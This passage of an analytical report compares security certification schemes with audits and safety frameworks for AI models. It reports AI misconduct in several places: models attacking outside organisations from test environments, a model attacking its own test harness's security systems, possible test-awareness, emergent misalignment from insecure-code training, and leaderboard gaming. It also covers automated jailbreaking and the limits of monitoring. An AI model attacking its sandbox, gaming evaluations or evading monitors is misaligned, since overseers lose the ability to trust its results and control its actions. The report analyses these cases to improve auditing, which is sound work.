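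The order forbids agencies to require a licence or advance approval, so if reviewers discover on day 29 that a model can break into hospital networks, they have to persuade the company to delay the release. Most companies probably would, if only because they would look terrible if someone then used the model to attack a hospital. But the review depends on the company's cooperation at the end as well as at the beginning.

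Thirty days before public release is also too late for some risks. By then the company's own staff may have been using the model for months, and the OpenAI models that attacked other organisations in 2026 did so from test environments. A review meant to catch this kind of behaviour has to come before the company gives a model access to its own computers.

The National Research Council once proposed that independent experts examine a product's design early on, but that the detailed check of whether the vendor had implemented it correctly happen after release, through reports from customers. Products would reach the market promptly, and customers who were worried about security could wait. That was sensible for office computers, where the early customers bore most of the risk themselves. But an early customer of an AI model could use it to attack someone else, who could not have avoided that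 risk by waiting to buy the product.

### Matching the audit to the speed of change

A company's board might change once a year, its models every ten weeks and its misuse filters every few days. An annual audit, such as the one Illinois will require, is about right for the board. But it would miss most of the models, and any test of the filters would be out of date long before the next audit.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They would check different things at different speeds:

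- Auditors examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals.
- A major event, such as a new release or a serious incident, triggers an extra review.
- Automated monitoring runs all the time and looks for changes in the behaviour of the public interface or in the system's settings.

This seems clearly better than applying one timetable to everything, and it saves work, because auditors don't have to interview the board again every time someone adjusts a filter. The monitoring is the least proven part. It can detect when a model starts answering a known harmful question, but it will not detect a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has set it up to look for. Krywko quotes the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt making a similar point about having people review samples of real conversations, which he thinks does not help anyone "anticipate new problems before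 they happen".

AI certificates would also have to expire. Common Criteria certificates now normally last five years, and NIAP lists a product for two years unless the vendor acts to extend the listing. For AI, a fixed expiry date is useful mainly as a backstop, because the system will usually have changed before then.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, an auditor might certify that a model's safeguards resist attack as long as the weights match a given fingerprint, the filter is at least as strict as it was in the test, and the model has no access to a computer terminal. If the company gives the model a terminal, the finding lapses that day. Software could check all three conditions without an auditor.

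Customers would need some warning before a certificate lapses. A hospital whose rules require a certified model may have to switch off a system that is no more dangerous than it was the day before. A short grace period would help, except where the auditors have found a serious flaw.

### Which changes are material

Certifying AI systems requires deciding which changes are big enough to end a certificate. The EU legal term for such a change is "substantial modification", but nobody has yet found a good general test for it in AI.

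In ordinary software, engineers can often use the design to show that a change doesn't require a new evaluation. If the code that draws the menus can't reach the code that checks passwords, a new menu doesn't require one. A trained model has no such separation between its parts. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and the resulting model also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. An engineer who had looked only at the training data might well have called this a small change to the model's programming skills.

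Changes outside the weights can matter just as much. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. The company blamed a change to Grok's instructions, which included not being afraid to offend people, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. A certificate tied only to the fingerprint of the weights would have remained valid.

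A rule that treats every change as material would be safe but useless, since companies adjust their systems all the time. Letting the company decide would be convenient, and is roughly where assurance continuity starts, but the company would have an obvious reason to call its changes minor. Another option is to run the same tests before and after the change and end the certificate if the results differ by more than a set amount. This takes little work and is fairly objective. It would probably have caught the change to Grok, but it might have missed Betley and colleagues' model if the tests had covered only programming, and it would miss any change that affects behaviour only outside the tests.

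A better approach would be to treat every change as material unless the auditors have agreed otherwise in advance, as the European patch rules do for minor changes. The following invented list shows what such an agreement might contain.

| Change | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake in the chat window | None |
| Making a misuse filter stricter | Stays valid while auditors check the change |
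| Rewriting the model's hidden instructions | Stays valid if the model passes the agreed tests again |
| Further training of any kind | Lapses until auditors have repeated the main tests |
| Giving the model a new tool, such as a computer terminal | Findings about misuse and autonomous behaviour lapse |
| Outsiders publish a jailbreak that works | Finding about safeguards lapses, although the company changed nothing |

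Auditors would have to revise the list as they learned which changes cause trouble. The company should also keep a record of every change, including the ones it considered trivial, so that the auditors can pick some at random and see whether they agree.

### Whether AI can speed up the evaluation

AI can already do some of the evaluation work. The US government's interest in early access grew partly out of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With such a model, evaluators could spend days searching the ordinary software around an AI system, such as its sandbox, for flaws that might take human experts months to find.

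Automation can also help evaluators test misuse filters. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described an automated attack, boundary point jailbreaking, that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's filters, which had previously taken skilled people a great deal of work to defeat. An evaluator could rerun an attack like this after every change to the filter, which would make monitoring much more demanding than checking that the filter is still switched on.

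AI would save less time on the rest of an evaluation. Suppose an evaluation takes 12 months, and the vendor spends 6 of them writing documents. If AI did all the writing instantly, the evaluation would still take 6 months. With a new version every 3 months, the certificate would arrive two versions late instead of four. Interviews, arguments about what a result means and the final decision would take about as long as before. AI could also produce any amount of the paperwork that, according to Lipner, only the evaluators wanted.

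AI also speeds up developers. The number of versions by which a certificate lags depends on the ratio of evaluation time to release interval, so if AI halves both, the lag stays the same. To keep up with the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, auditors would also have to work twice as fast, with far less computing power and far fewer staff than the company.

Auditors also have to decide which AI to trust. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information too sensitive for a company to share directly, which could save weeks of negotiation over access. But if the company's own model writes the summaries, the auditors are relying on the system they are supposed to be checking. They should at least use a model from another developer, and have a person with the right clearance compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals.

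## Whether certified products were more secure, and how certification becomes a checklist

In the late 1990s an industry grew up around finding flaws in commercial software, and its results were discouraging for certification. Lipner, citing a 2008 talk at the Common Criteria's own conference, writes that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others, despite their long and expensive evaluations. By 2005 the people running some of the national schemes were starting to doubt that the process worked.

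### What the flaw records show

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, collected the public documents for 5,356 Common Criteria certificates. Their software compared each product's maker, name and version with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known security flaws. When two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were right. The software linked 3,114 flaws to 362 certified products. Most of the flaws were familiar programming mistakes, much like those in open-source software.

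The researchers then calculated rank correlations to see whether products with higher grades had fewer or milder flaws while their certificates were valid. These correlations run from −1 (a higher grade always goes with fewer or milder flaws) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a higher grade always goes with more or worse flaws).

| What the grade measures | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
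|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Control over versions and changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Coverage of the developer's tests | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |

So a product's EAL was almost no help in predicting how many flaws people would report in it, and only a little help in predicting how severe they would be. Janovsky and colleagues call the relation with severity strong. That seems generous, since a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity rankings. Average severity can be calculated only for products with at least one known flaw, so this result rests on a few hundred products at most. If the kinds of product that tend to get high grades also tend to have mild flaws, the grades would look useful even if evaluation achieved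 nothing.

The counts are even harder to interpret because people find flaws where they look for them. Suppose two products each contain 100 hidden flaws. One runs in millions of offices, and researchers have found 60 of its flaws. The other runs in 50 offices, and researchers have found two. The second product looks thirty times as secure, although both have the same number of flaws. Windows, one of the most closely studied products in the world, was certified at EAL4, so this effect could hide a real benefit of higher grades. It could also make higher grades look more beneficial than they are, if highly graded specialist products get little attention. The correlations don't adjust for how widely people use a product.

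There are smaller problems too. The software found a matching database entry for only 13% of the certificates, and it counted flaws in parts of a product that the evaluation had left out. About 41% of the flaws were already public when the product was certified. Vendors may have patched some of these before certification, but the certification documents rarely make this clear.

The study also compares certified products only with each other, so it can't show whether they are more secure than uncertified ones. A fairer test would give the same skilled attackers equal time with both kinds. AI evaluators are ahead in measuring this, because the UK AI Security Institute already records how long its experts need to jailbreak each model. If AI models ever get assurance levels, researchers should publish these times for both graded and ungraded models, to show whether the grades predict how long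 a model resists jailbreaking.

### ROCA

An RSA key, used to encrypt data or sign documents, depends on two large secret prime numbers. In 2017 researchers announced a flaw, which they named ROCA, in a software library on Infineon's security chips. The library chose these primes by a shortcut that left a pattern, so there were far fewer possible primes than the length of the keys suggested. An attacker who had only the public half of a key could work out the private half. The researchers estimated that breaking a common type of key would take one processor core at most about 100 years, so a thousand rented cores could do it in about five weeks.

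The chips were certified at high assurance levels. The laboratories' detailed reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator ever studied how the library chose its primes. But the pattern was visible in the public keys, and a laboratory could have generated as many keys as it wanted.

Certification also helped the flaw spread. Smart card makers often build on a chip that is already certified, and they don't have to evaluate the chip again. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, traced such dependencies among 5,394 certified products. The product with the most dependents was an Infineon chip with the ROCA library, which 77 other certified products relied on directly or indirectly.

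Estonia's national identity cards, which citizens also use to vote online, contained the faulty library. An Austrian organisation had warned EU governments in June 2017, but its memo named only two products from another company. Estonia's government learned in early September, shortly before municipal elections, that its cards were vulnerable. Janovsky and colleagues later followed the references from the two products in the memo and found more than a hundred related certificates, but not Estonia's. Its cards used a different chip with the same library, so a search had to start from the library to find them.

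Companies that build products on a general-purpose AI model are in a similar position. If many of them rely on one favourable audit of the model, they all inherit any flaws the auditors missed. A company also can't tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects its product unless it knows which model the product uses.

### EUCLEAK

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) demonstrated another flaw in Infineon's chips using the YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when logging in. To sign a message, the chip performs a calculation on a secret number, and the calculation time depends slightly on that number. Roche measured the timing with an electromagnetic probe held over the chip and recovered the signing key, which is enough to clone the device. An attacker needs a few minutes with the opened device and then up to a day of computing.

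The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability analysis. The laboratories could read the source code, whereas Roche had to work out the algorithm from its electromagnetic traces. Infineon had added a defence that multiplied the secret number by a random one, but the random number was too short. The evaluators had some excuse, because Roche found no earlier attack of this kind on the algorithm, and specialists had considered it safe.

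It is hard to say whether the certificates were wrong. In the Common Criteria's general points table, Roche's attack scores 6 for expertise, 4 for specialised equipment and 1 for brief access to the device, a total of 11. If finding the flaw took more than six months, that adds 19 points, and the total of 30 is above the limit even for EAL7. Smart card laboratories use their own version of the table, so this is only a rough guide. On that reckoning, the chips deserved their grades until Roche published his method. After that, attackers no longer had to find the flaw themselves, so the score fell to about 11, which is too low for anything above EAL3, even though the chips had not changed.

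Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) later issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. In 2026 the BSI certified another chip family from Roche's list of probably affected products, again with the top grade for vulnerability analysis (BSI, 2026). A buyer who looks only at the grade can't tell whether a certificate was issued before or after the discovery.

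### The PIN-entry terminals

The card terminals that Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson attacked in 2008 failed much more simply. The Protection Profile for such terminals required them to detect a tapping device "with a high probability" or respond so that it did no harm. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes one model, the Ingenico i3300. A criminal could push a paper clip through a small hole in its case and reach a wire that carried card details and PINs unencrypted. The tapping device would fit in a compartment at the back of the terminal. Criminals were already carrying out similar attacks.

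In this case the requirement was right, but the testing was bad. People still confuse "evaluated" with "certified". For example, Patel (2026), a former laboratory evaluator, calls the terminal "certified" in *SoK*, a study of how evaluations go wrong, but the terminal was never certified.

The banks also used certification against their customers. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank could argue that the equipment was certified, so the customer must have been careless with their PIN or be lying. Often the bank didn't disclose the certification report, so the customer had no way to show what the evaluators had failed to test.

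### Whether attack testing improved smart cards

Smart cards are the usual example of certification that works. Specialist laboratories test the chips by attacking them with probes and lasers and by measuring their power use. German and Dutch rules require the laboratories to re-examine the oldest certified part every 18 months in some combined evaluations. In the 1990s, pirates cloned pay-television cards with fairly cheap equipment. Recent published attacks on certified chips have usually needed much more skill. For instance, an earlier attack by Roche and a colleague on Google's Titan security key needed about ten hours with the device.

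Janovsky and colleagues found records of only two distinct flaws in certified smart cards, which make up about a third of all certificates. This seems to support the claim, but the smart card industry mostly doesn't report its flaws to the public database, so the researchers left these products out of their correlations.

Smart cards also improved for other reasons. Banks and television companies were losing money to fraud, so they had good reason to demand stronger chips. According to Roche, manufacturers also keep the chips' functions to a bare minimum, which leaves attackers less to work with and evaluators less to check. We can't tell how much the laboratories contributed, because we don't know what would have happened without them. In the table above, control over versions and changes is as strongly related to severity as attack testing is, so the table doesn't single out attack testing.

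The claim is probably true for physical attacks that the laboratories already know about, since they can try each new one on the next chip they test. But no laboratory had ROCA or EUCLEAK on its list of attacks to try. Another flaw, Minerva, probably arose because a card maker called the wrong function. The documentation for a certified component described a secure version of a calculation and a fast, unprotected one, and the card apparently used the fast one. The evaluators of the finished card could have caught the mistake by checking the card against that documentation, but they missed it.

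The smart card laboratories are a good guide to testing AI misuse filters, where attackers reuse and adapt known jailbreaks. They are a poorer guide to testing whether a language model has learned something dangerous, because a language model has far more functions than a smart card.

### How an evaluation turns into paperwork

Evaluations that produce useless paperwork usually do so because of poor incentives, not because evaluators intend it. When buyers ask only whether a product is certified, vendors have no reason to pay for more than the cheapest evaluation that will earn a certificate. Vendors then prefer quick and undemanding laboratories, and if a certified product later fails, the consequences for the people involved are so minor that nobody has to change anything.

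Certification starts to become a checklist with the documents. Under the Orange Book, vendors wrote design documents that their own engineers didn't use, and they could also change their products to suit the evaluators. Lipner describes a vendor that had an unusual way of controlling access to files. The evaluators made the company build a tool, possibly a useful one, that displayed the access rights in a form they could understand.

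Patel saw similar problems at an accredited American laboratory between 2019 and 2021. A functional specification should describe what each of a product's interfaces does, but some vendors assembled theirs from datasheets, which describe what the product is for. Others copied claims from the previous model. In his example, a Security Target lists twelve encryption options but the device offers nine. The instructions for putting a product into its certified configuration are usually in a separate supplement, and administrators can run the product for years without knowing it exists. Even evaluators who followed the instructions sometimes got so lost that they had to reset the device to its factory settings. Patel is one evaluator from one laboratory and doesn't claim to know how common each problem is. Still, a careful engineer would have caught most of them by trying to use the document.

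Testing also drifts towards what is easy to check. A network device often has to meet the same requirements when it answers a connection and when it starts one. Answering is easy to test because the evaluator can start the connection from a computer full of test tools. But many devices give the evaluator no convenient way to make them start a connection, so that direction is tested less thoroughly, and the difference doesn't appear on the certificate. The prescribed tests also cover each setting separately, so evaluators don't have to check how two features interact.

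Buyers are most likely to overestimate the vulnerability analysis. Under the American profiles, evaluators search public sources for known flaws in the product and try attacks based on what they find, at the skill level of a basic attacker. If the product contains an outdated library that the vendor hasn't mentioned, the search won't turn up the library's flaws.

By the end of an evaluation, the evaluators know which parts of the product they tested hard and which they barely touched, but most buyers learn only that it passed. Patel says that the certificate reduces all of this to "one bit". Purchasing rules such as "C2 by '92" then require that result. A panellist at a 2004 National Academies workshop said of products with a C2 rating that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't."

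A pass-or-fail result is even less informative when the evaluation's scope is narrow. Murdoch and colleagues describe the IBM 4758, a device in which banks kept their encryption keys. It had the highest grade under the American standard for such hardware, with layers of mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors to stop anyone from opening it. But the evaluation left out the software that decided which keys an employee could extract. Without opening the device, an attacker could get this software to accept two short, weak keys as the halves of one strong key. Cracking the weak keys took two days of computing in 2001, after which the attacker could read every key that the device exported.

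Failures like this might have forced certifiers to improve if anyone had been penalised for them. But in 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and strict laboratories complained that they lost business. Vendors don't seem to lose certificates over flaws either. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that ended within a year, far sooner than normal, and only two of those products had a reported flaw.

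They also read 25 maintenance updates for products with known flaws. One vendor took three years to fix three flaws that were already public before its product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off. Several updates stated that the flaws were outside the scope of the evaluation, but the reasoning was in a confidential document.

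### The same steps in AI

Certification of AI systems is especially prone to relying on easy tests. A laboratory can check a firewall against a list of requirements, one item at a time. Patel points out that a machine-learning component has no such list, since its behaviour is learned, and that it isn't clear what a requirement for one should state. People who have to certify an AI model anyway will be tempted to use the lists that do exist, such as published benchmark questions and the documents a company is supposed to have.

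Developers have already tuned models to popular tests. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had taken second place, but it had entered an experimental version optimised for conversation. When the downloadable version was later ranked, it placed about 32nd. In Common Criteria terms, Meta had advertised the result for a different target of evaluation from the one it released.

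Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but selecting the best of many scores does inflate the result. If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations above the true level. A company that publishes only its best result can therefore look better without improving anything, even if every number it publishes is accurate. An AI certificate should state how many versions the developer tested and how often.

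Published test questions also become less useful over time. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that most developers had used to compare their models. It found that leading models, including its own, could recall parts of some published solutions, and that many of the problems that models kept failing had faulty tests, which rejected correct answers. The benchmark had been a good one, and it is doubtful that every developer cheated, since the problems were on the internet and models learn from it.

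Developers want to pass these tests because a high score is good advertising. In a certification scheme, the score would also decide whether they can sell the product, so they would be more tempted to train models for the test. Evaluators could partly remedy this by writing new questions of the same difficulty each time and publishing the gap between scores on the old and new questions. A model that does much better on the old questions has probably learned the test.

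AI audits have also been narrow. The Hugging Face investigation excluded training, and METR's long study of Anthropic covered only the acceleration of research. Both were useful and had openly stated limits. The risk is that a customer or politician will hear that outsiders "audited" the company and assume they examined everything, much as bank customers did not know that nobody had evaluated the software on the 4758.

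A buyer's checklist could do the same damage. If a purchasing form has only one box, marked "AI certified", a company can honestly tick it with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers only its management of AI. Hospitals and agencies should ask separately for the scope, the date and the worst finding.

The lack of penalties for auditors is the easiest problem to fix before an AI scheme starts. After every serious incident, the scheme should publish who audited the system, whether the part that failed was within the audit's scope, and what the auditors wrote about it. Auditors who missed an obvious flaw would then have trouble finding their next client, while those who missed one that was very hard to find would suffer little.

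### Whether a weak certificate is better than none

The evidence above mostly supports Baker's verdict that security standards and testing have been "at best a partial success". A product's EAL hardly predicted how many flaws it had, and serious flaws survived for years in chips with the best certificates available. But without even a weak certificate, buyers usually have only the vendor's unchecked claims to rely on.

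Even a shallow evaluation catches some things. Patel says that if the vendor honestly lists its product's components, the search for known flaws reliably finds the ones that come with outdated libraries, along with other basic mistakes. A flawed product can also still be far better than what people would use instead. Roche insists that people should keep using their YubiKeys, because an attack that requires stealing the device and opening it is a much smaller danger than the fake login pages the device protects against.

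Certification paperwork has also helped researchers trace faulty components, though that probably wasn't its intended purpose. The Common Criteria makes vendors publish their Security Targets. The researchers who discovered Minerva and the Titan flaw used these and the certification reports to find other products with the same faulty component, which took them between half a day and two days. Janovsky and colleagues repeated the Titan search in 15 minutes with their software and found 15 more certificates that referred to the vulnerable library. Uncertified products don't have these public records. Even if AI grades turn out to predict very little, a public record of which products use which model and which filter would be worth having when someone finds a serious flaw.

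A weak certificate is worse than none when people treat it as proof and can't see the evidence behind it. If a bank couldn't have called its terminals "evaluated", it would have had to produce other evidence that they were secure, and a customer could have challenged that evidence. An AI company whose model has harmed someone will be just as keen to point to its certificate, so the person harmed should be able to read the evaluation report.

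## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks compared with assurance levels

Most of the safety grades given to AI models by the end of 2026 came from the companies that built them. The largest developers publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company says it will apply stronger safeguards. A rating like OpenAI's "Critical" measures how dangerous a model is. A buyer could easily confuse it with an EAL, which measures how thoroughly a product has been examined.

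### The three company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

- Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- Novel chemical or biological weapons: a well-funded team can use a model to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, when it would otherwise have to recruit one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.
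- Misalignment in high-stakes settings: people rely on AI systems so much, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research: AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it doubles the pace of AI progress.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it will do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model can help develop novel weapons, for example, Anthropic will extend its existing protections to more kinds of request. It thinks developers in general should also be able to argue convincingly that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or misuse stolen weights. But it says of these wider recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

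Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board's members. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the risk unavoidable.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, with two levels for each. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High", and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Sandbagging has no threshold because OpenAI considered it too poorly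 understood and was still working out how to test for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still assesses models in the same three areas.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels in areas including weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. In April 2026 the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels. As the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains, the lower levels trigger an assessment and some safeguards when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical. An internal body must approve a safety case before Google DeepMind releases a model widely, according to ConductAtlas' third-party summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

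So all three companies decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold.

### What became of the AI Safety Levels

Anthropic based its first policy, in September 2023, on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling microbes. A laboratory at level 1 works with microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and its staff need little more than gloves and a sink. At level 4, which is for viruses like Ebola, staff may wear sealed suits with their own air supply. Biologists separately grade the microbes themselves into four risk groups. A laboratory chooses its biosafety level by considering the microbe's risk group and the work it plans to do.

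Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) originally covered both capabilities and safeguards, so "ASL-2" could describe either a model or the protections around it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In October 2024 Anthropic limited ASLs to safeguards and used separate capability thresholds to determine which safeguards a model needed. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

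Anthropic stopped defining AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for future models when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had found that listing the necessary controls in advance was "overly rigid", and it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make instead. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" as the name for a set of protections on existing models, which it says it will maintain or improve.

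Anthropic has also dropped its general promise to pause. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong safety argument, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker.

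Anthropic has in effect moved from something like an Orange Book class, with a fixed list of requirements, to a safety case. This is probably better engineering, for the reasons that first made safety cases attractive. But an outsider could have checked each control on the old list, whereas the strength of an argument is a matter of opinion, and at Anthropic that judgment rests mostly with management.

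### Hazard, safeguards and assurance

A capability threshold describes how dangerous a system could be, and a safeguard level describes how strong its protections are. An assurance level describes how well someone has checked either claim.

| Scale | What it grades | The model's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The harm the model could do without protections | High: it can break into well-defended networks |
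| Safeguard level | The attackers that its protections can stop | High, according to the developer |
| Assurance level | How thoroughly outsiders have checked | Low: they ran three weeks of tests through an API |

Strong protections make up for the danger if they work, but the evidence that they work is three weeks of testing. A customer who saw only the first two rows might take it for granted. A chess program could get the opposite grades because it is harmless, it has no safeguards, and an auditor could establish both facts very thoroughly.

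The best-known safeguard scale for AI is RAND's, which covers the security of model weights. In 2024, RAND researchers defined five levels, each by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop from stealing the weights.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, such as a crime syndicate |
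| SL4 | A hundred people with a year and up to $10 million, such as a state agency on a routine operation |
| SL5 | A thousand people with years and up to $1 billion, for a leading state's top priority |

Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4 once models can help develop novel weapons or automate AI research. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind's framework uses a level called 2+, which is SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

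Because RAND's scale describes the attacker at each level, a company's claim can be tested by simulating that attacker. A company that says it has reached SL3 could hire ten professionals, give them $1 million and several months, and see whether they can steal the weights. One failed break-in wouldn't prove much, but it would be far better evidence than the company's word. At SL4 only a government could run a realistic test, and at SL5 even a government might struggle. Common Criteria laboratories also score attackers by their time and skill, but they have to attempt attacks before a product gets its grade, while a company can announce that it is at SL3 before anyone has tried to break in.

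### GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating

On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on 1 September with a definite rating, the first Critical rating the company had given. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

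- It can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and work out how to exploit them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's evidence included a test of exploiting known flaws. Astra scored 100% on it, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests on a hardened browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a web page file.

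Irregular, an outside firm, saw similar abilities. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so on an ordinary computer an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It planned to at first give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and to monitor the model's reasoning so it could automatically stop unauthorised actions.

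Stronger outside evidence came three months after the rating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many good security practices and, unlike earlier AISI networks, contains no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times out of 11, and GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, succeeded 12 times out of 12. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

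Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network. However, the test covered only one network, nobody was actively defending it, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The results are good evidence for the condition about attacks on hardened targets, but weaker evidence for the condition about real-world systems, which requires success against "many" of them.

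A company's statement that its product is dangerous still needs to be checked. A claim like "our model is the best hacker in the world" is also an advertisement, and a government that plans its defences around that claim needs to know whether it's true.

AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results measure only the hazard. Most of the published evidence about the safeguards comes from OpenAI. In the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring. Still, a refusal rate doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a reliable jailbreak.

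OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated a hacking benchmark, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions outside jailbreak testing, but the published outside evidence that Astra was dangerous was much more detailed than the published outside evidence that its protections worked.

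The AISI result also affects RAND's scale, because an attacker with $10,000, the budget for SL2, could pay for about 60 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. The attacker would first need a version without safeguards. But if comparable models become freely available, RAND's scale will badly underestimate what an attacker can do with a small budget, because it is based on the number of human hackers.

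### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In November 2026 Anthropic graded the pace of its own research, a broader subject than a single model. Under its policy, the automated-research threshold is met if the company observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress, AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses 3 times as much computing power and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, a 9-fold improvement overall. Two such years give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), which the company would need to achieve in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because they would still need computing power for their experiments.

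Nobody can measure this precisely. In February, Anthropic (2026) said it was getting harder to confidently rule out that an earlier version of the threshold had been crossed, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR had access to a private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, but the data are too uncertain to distinguish this from 2. METR thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

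On 9 November Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day it filed an amended prospectus for potential investors and declared the threshold met. It said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the first is about a particular model and the second is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

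The filing doesn't name the future models, estimate the acceleration or give a date. METR had studied the past acceleration at length and had seen some forecasts for future models, but could not describe those forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them. The public therefore can't check the forecasts behind the grade. METR's assessment also came out five days before the announcement, so it does not review that decision.

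Acting on expectations was still reasonable, because faster research affects benchmark scores only after it has produced a better model. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously identified an acceleration only after it had happened. A company can prepare for a product that doesn't exist yet, even though a Common Criteria laboratory couldn't certify it.

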